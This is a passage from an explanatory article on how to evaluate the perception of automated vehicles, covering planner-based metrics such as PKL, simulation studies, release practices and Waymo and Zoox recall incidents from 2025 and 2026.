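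The UN rules for automated driving rely even less on counting test runs. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", in the wording Spence quotes. If another car cuts in too late for a competent and careful human driver to avoid a collision, the collision doesn't count as a failure. The UN's broader approach to automated driving systems gives more weight to an audited safety case, in which the developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, than to any fixed set of track tests.

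In 2025, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory AEB standard for light vehicles to replace a voluntary one.

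## Testing perception by how the vehicle drives

The no-contact track tests judge a car by whether it stops, regardless of what its detector reported. Researchers have applied the same idea to perception, as the main alternative to a full-detection test. They feed the detector's output into the driving software and measure how much the driving changes. A missed object that leaves the car's path unchanged does not count against the detector, so researchers don't have to define a critical zone or choose weights.

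### Comparing two planned paths

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced an early version, the planning KL-divergence (PKL). It works as follows:

1. Train a neural network as a planner. It receives a map and the positions of nearby objects over the past two seconds, and predicts where the car will go. Philion and colleagues used 1.2 million paths that vehicles took in nuScenes recordings.
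2. Give the planner the true objects. For each quarter-second step, it outputs a probability for every 30-centimetre square around the car. The predictions reach up to four seconds ahead, according to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024).
3. Give the same planner the objects that the detector reported.
4. Measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and add up the differences over all steps.

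If $p_t(x)$ is the probability of square $x$ at step $t$ with the true objects, and $q_t(x)$ the probability with the detected ones, the score is

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x p_t(x)\,\ln\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

A perfect detector scores 0, and a higher score is worse.

Suppose there is only one step and two squares, one just before a pedestrian and one beyond her. With the true objects, the planner gives a 90 percent probability to stopping and 10 percent to driving on. The detector misses the pedestrian, and the probabilities swap:

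$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76$$

If the detector instead misses a parked car and the probability of stopping falls only from 90 to 88 percent, the score is about 0.002. Recall would count both misses equally.

Philion and colleagues found that PKL rose when they deleted vehicles that were close or moving fast, while the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) stayed about the same. They also deleted objects one at a time and found that the objects that mattered most were not always the nearest. An evaluator could use this method to list critical objects, but the list would depend on the planner and would leave out cyclists if the planner ignored them.

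PKL also measures how much the plan changed rather than how dangerous the change was. A phantom object that makes the planner stop on a clear road swaps the same two probabilities, so it also scores 1.76. MEGVII, a leading detector at the time, had its worst result when a phantom just in front of the car made the truck ahead seem to be reversing. Needless braking does far less harm than hitting a pedestrian, so a limit on PKL could not replace a limit on missed objects.

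To check PKL against human judgement, Philion and colleagues showed online workers two sets of artificial detection errors in the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. They chose scenes on which PKL and NDS disagreed, and 79 percent of 730 responses sided with PKL. This is modest support, since some of the workers' comments suggest they misunderstood the task. The planner was also fairly rough, as its most likely position was on average 1.27 metres from where the car went. Philion and colleagues don't recommend PKL as the only measure, and note that a robotaxi has to detect people on the pavement accurately even when they don't affect its path.

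### Later evaluations of planner-based scores

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared PKL with mAP on three detectors and found that the two agreed overall but differed in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. They differed most clearly when the car was stationary. The MEGVII detector's PKL was 0.13 with the car stationary and 1.35 with it moving slowly, although its mAP was almost the same (0.49 and 0.51). Detection errors change a stationary car's plan very little, so missing a pedestrian just before the car sets off might barely raise PKL. The planner also has no information about whether the car is meant to turn left or right at an intersection, which the paper suggests correcting.

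An unchanged path can hide a serious error in moving traffic too. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives an example in which phantom objects near the car hardly changed its path or PKL, but greatly changed the costs the planner had calculated for its options. In a slightly different scene, the planner might have chosen a different path as a result. The paper proposes scoring those costs instead of the final path.

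Some evidence also supports involving the planner. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) replaced a detector with simplified models that imitate its errors. Models that seemed to fit the detector's data about equally well led to visibly different driving. Two detectors with similar error statistics could therefore lead to quite different driving, and counting hits and misses might not reveal the difference.

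The most direct test comes from Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They took eight lidar detector designs, each at half and full training, and put the resulting 16 detectors into the same simulated car. The car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in heavy traffic. They then checked which scores, calculated from logs of those drives, best predicted how well each detector's car had driven:

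| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the two planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between the ends of the two paths | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The metrics in the last two rows use the same idea as PKL but measure the distance between the paths in metres. They predicted collisions less well than plain average precision, which does not use the planner.

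This result undermines the claim that planner-based scores are automatically closer to real driving, but doesn't settle the matter. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner and did not test PKL. With 16 data points, the 95 percent intervals for the correlation with collisions overlap a lot, running from about 0.74 to 0.97 for average precision and from about 0.44 to 0.92 for the average path distance. The half-trained detectors also widened the differences between systems, and a score that separates good detectors from mediocre ones may not separate two good ones.

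Average precision weighted towards nearby objects predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.955. This fits Liao and colleagues' simulator results, where adding a score for covering the near side of objects also improved the prediction. But the weighted precision predicted the overall driving score less well, because it favours cautious cars that complete less of their route.

### Closed-loop simulation

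PKL compares plans without carrying them out. A closed-loop simulation moves the car as its software commands, then generates the sensor data the car would receive from its new position, so an error can grow, shrink or disappear as the car drives on. A recording can't show this. In the 16-second miss that Kaul and colleagues found, for example, a different car was driving and slowed down by itself.

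Closed-loop tests matter most for late detections, which may be harmless or fatal depending on the response. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects a person standing in its lane 22 metres ahead:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 6 m/s² at once | Stops 5.9 m short |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.4 s | Stops 0.4 m short |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² after 1 s | Hits the person at 35 km/h |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² at once | Hits the person at 28 km/h |

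The detector would pass a gate with a 20-metre deadline in all four cases. It would fail if it found the person only at 17 metres, even though a car braking immediately at 6 m/s² would still stop almost a metre short of the person.

Simulated driving can fail to reveal perception errors. A car can miss a pedestrian completely and still not hit her because she happens to walk out of its way. Parts of the simulation may also be easier than real driving. In the study by Schreier and colleagues, the simulator supplied the car's current lane and the state of the traffic lights.

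Testing this way is also slow. Testing one detector on all 36 routes took three days on a single graphics processor, while calculating the ordinary scores took about four minutes. Developers can run many simulations in parallel, but they still can't drive through every version of every scene.

### Systems that produce no object list

A full-detection gate compares a detector's list of objects with the ground truth. An end-to-end system, however, learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or steering commands, and may never produce a list to compare.

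One solution is to train the network to output object boxes as well as a path. SparseDrive does this, and an evaluator can test its boxes like those of any other detector. Passing is weaker evidence here, though, because the part of the network that plans the path may rely on other internal signals, so a cyclist could appear among the boxes without influencing the path. Detection and planning also don't always improve together. With EC-IoU training, SparseDrive planned safer paths despite a lower detection score.

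An evaluator can also skip the bounding boxes and test whether the vehicle responds to an object. Philion and colleagues deleted objects from the planner's input one at a time. For an end-to-end system, a tester could run a simulated scene twice, with and without a pedestrian in the lane, and compare the planned paths. If the paths are the same, the system has in effect missed the pedestrian. The test only works in scenes where the right path clearly depends on the pedestrian, since a car should often ignore someone standing well back on the pavement. The result also depends on planning as well as perception, because a car that detected the pedestrian but drove on would fail in the same way as one that never detected her.

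A third option is to give the car a separate emergency brake with its own detector, as GatedVLA does. The evaluator can then apply the pass/fail test for full detection to the brake's detector, even if the main system doesn't produce a list of objects. Scenario tests are still necessary with all three options, because none of them shows that the whole car drives safely.

### How driverless operators decide on release

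Favarò and colleagues don't disclose a full-detection gate in their account of Waymo's twelve release criteria. The closest thing is the minimum scores for groups of scenarios, which don't count missed objects. The recall reports that Waymo and its competitor Zoox filed after the incidents described below don't mention a full-detection gate either, though both companies could use one internally.

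The recall reports describe who decides when something goes wrong. In October 2025, Waymo's engineers traced a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's Field Safety Committee approved a fix on 30 October, outside the normal release schedule. Waymo validated the new software and installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, a separate Safety Board decided to conduct a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The report doesn't list the tests the fix had to pass.

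In California, a manufacturer also needs the DMV to approve its application before it can deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that cars must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing, and that the manufacturer must submit "a structured safety case" for the hardware, software and operations.

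Test mileage proves very little about rare failures. Even if a car drove 50,000 miles without one, the zero-failure bound would show with 95 percent confidence only that failures occur less than about once in 17,000 miles, so most of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case.

### Robotaxi incidents of 2025 and 2026

The school bus fault shows that a car can detect an object and still act wrongly. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, but some drove on before the bus had finished its stop. According to NHTSA's recall report, the software is designed not to obstruct priority vehicles such as buses, and in these cases it treated the car as being in the way and moved it. This led to 12 citations but no collisions.

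A pass/fail test requiring full detection of school buses would not have caught this fault. The rule about priority vehicles had existed for some time, but the fault appeared only after Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A developer therefore has to repeat driving tests after such a change, even if the detector has not changed.

That explanation covers only events up to mid-November 2025. Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses, and when NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall in November 2026, it noted that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, though it has not yet established why.

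In a later case, on 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant a prompt to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined the probable cause. But the car had clearly detected the bus, and a test of its software without the remote assistant could have missed the problem.

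NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an equally clear failure to act on a detection. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car detected that a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit might be impassable, but it slowed down and drove on. Waymo then kept its cars away from roads and weather with a higher risk of such floods while it worked on a permanent fix.

The freeway closures are harder to classify. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs, which makes this a perception failure. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. For these, the report states that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.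 Nobody outside Waymo can tell from this wording how many of the seven cases a better detector would have prevented.

Construction zones are also hard to put on a list of critical objects. A detector could find every cone, and the software would still have to infer that the cones close a lane. A pass/fail test could require the system to report the closed area, but the evaluator would then need ground truth for where the closure begins and ends.

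Waymo's June update improved construction-zone recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it might be in such a zone. But on 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November.

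Waymo then filed two more recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) gives no cause for the closed-lane events beyond "unusual circumstances", so they can't yet count as evidence about detection or planning. The other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked the officer from view.

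In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (NHTSA, 2026) attributes this partly to detection, saying the software may fail to "detect and respond to heavy smoke". Ordinary object lists include pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles but not smoke, so a detector could pass a test built on such a list and still have this fault.

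The cause of the most serious of these incidents is still unknown. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), investigators will examine whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time. Most pass/fail detection tests would not count a child hidden from view as a missed detection, but an evaluation of the car's driving could consider whether it should have been going more slowly.

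### Why evaluators need both tests

Most of the documented causes involve decisions that a detector test doesn't measure. This doesn't make the detector test redundant, because recall reports are a small and selective sample, and a company that catches detection failures before release will mostly have other kinds of failure on the road.

A detection test also gets more information from ordinary traffic. Showing that a system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. If one miss in 50 ends in a collision, a test that counts collisions needs about 150,000 encounters to show the same thing. Testers can reduce this number by staging dangerous scenes, but then they learn only about the scenes they thought to stage.

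Detection results stay valid when only the planner changes, while results from driving tests may not. However, a detector test can't show that a car will wait a second before braking, drive through a flood it has detected, or pull away too early in front of a school bus.

It makes sense to run both tests on the same encounters, because the disagreements are informative. If the car failed to detect a pedestrian but didn't hit her, the evaluator should check whether it avoided her by luck, and fail it on the detection test even if it passed the driving test. If it detected her in time and hit her anyway, improving the detector won't help. California is asking Waymo for both kinds of evidence. Potter reports that the company has to prove its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the freeways reopen to them.
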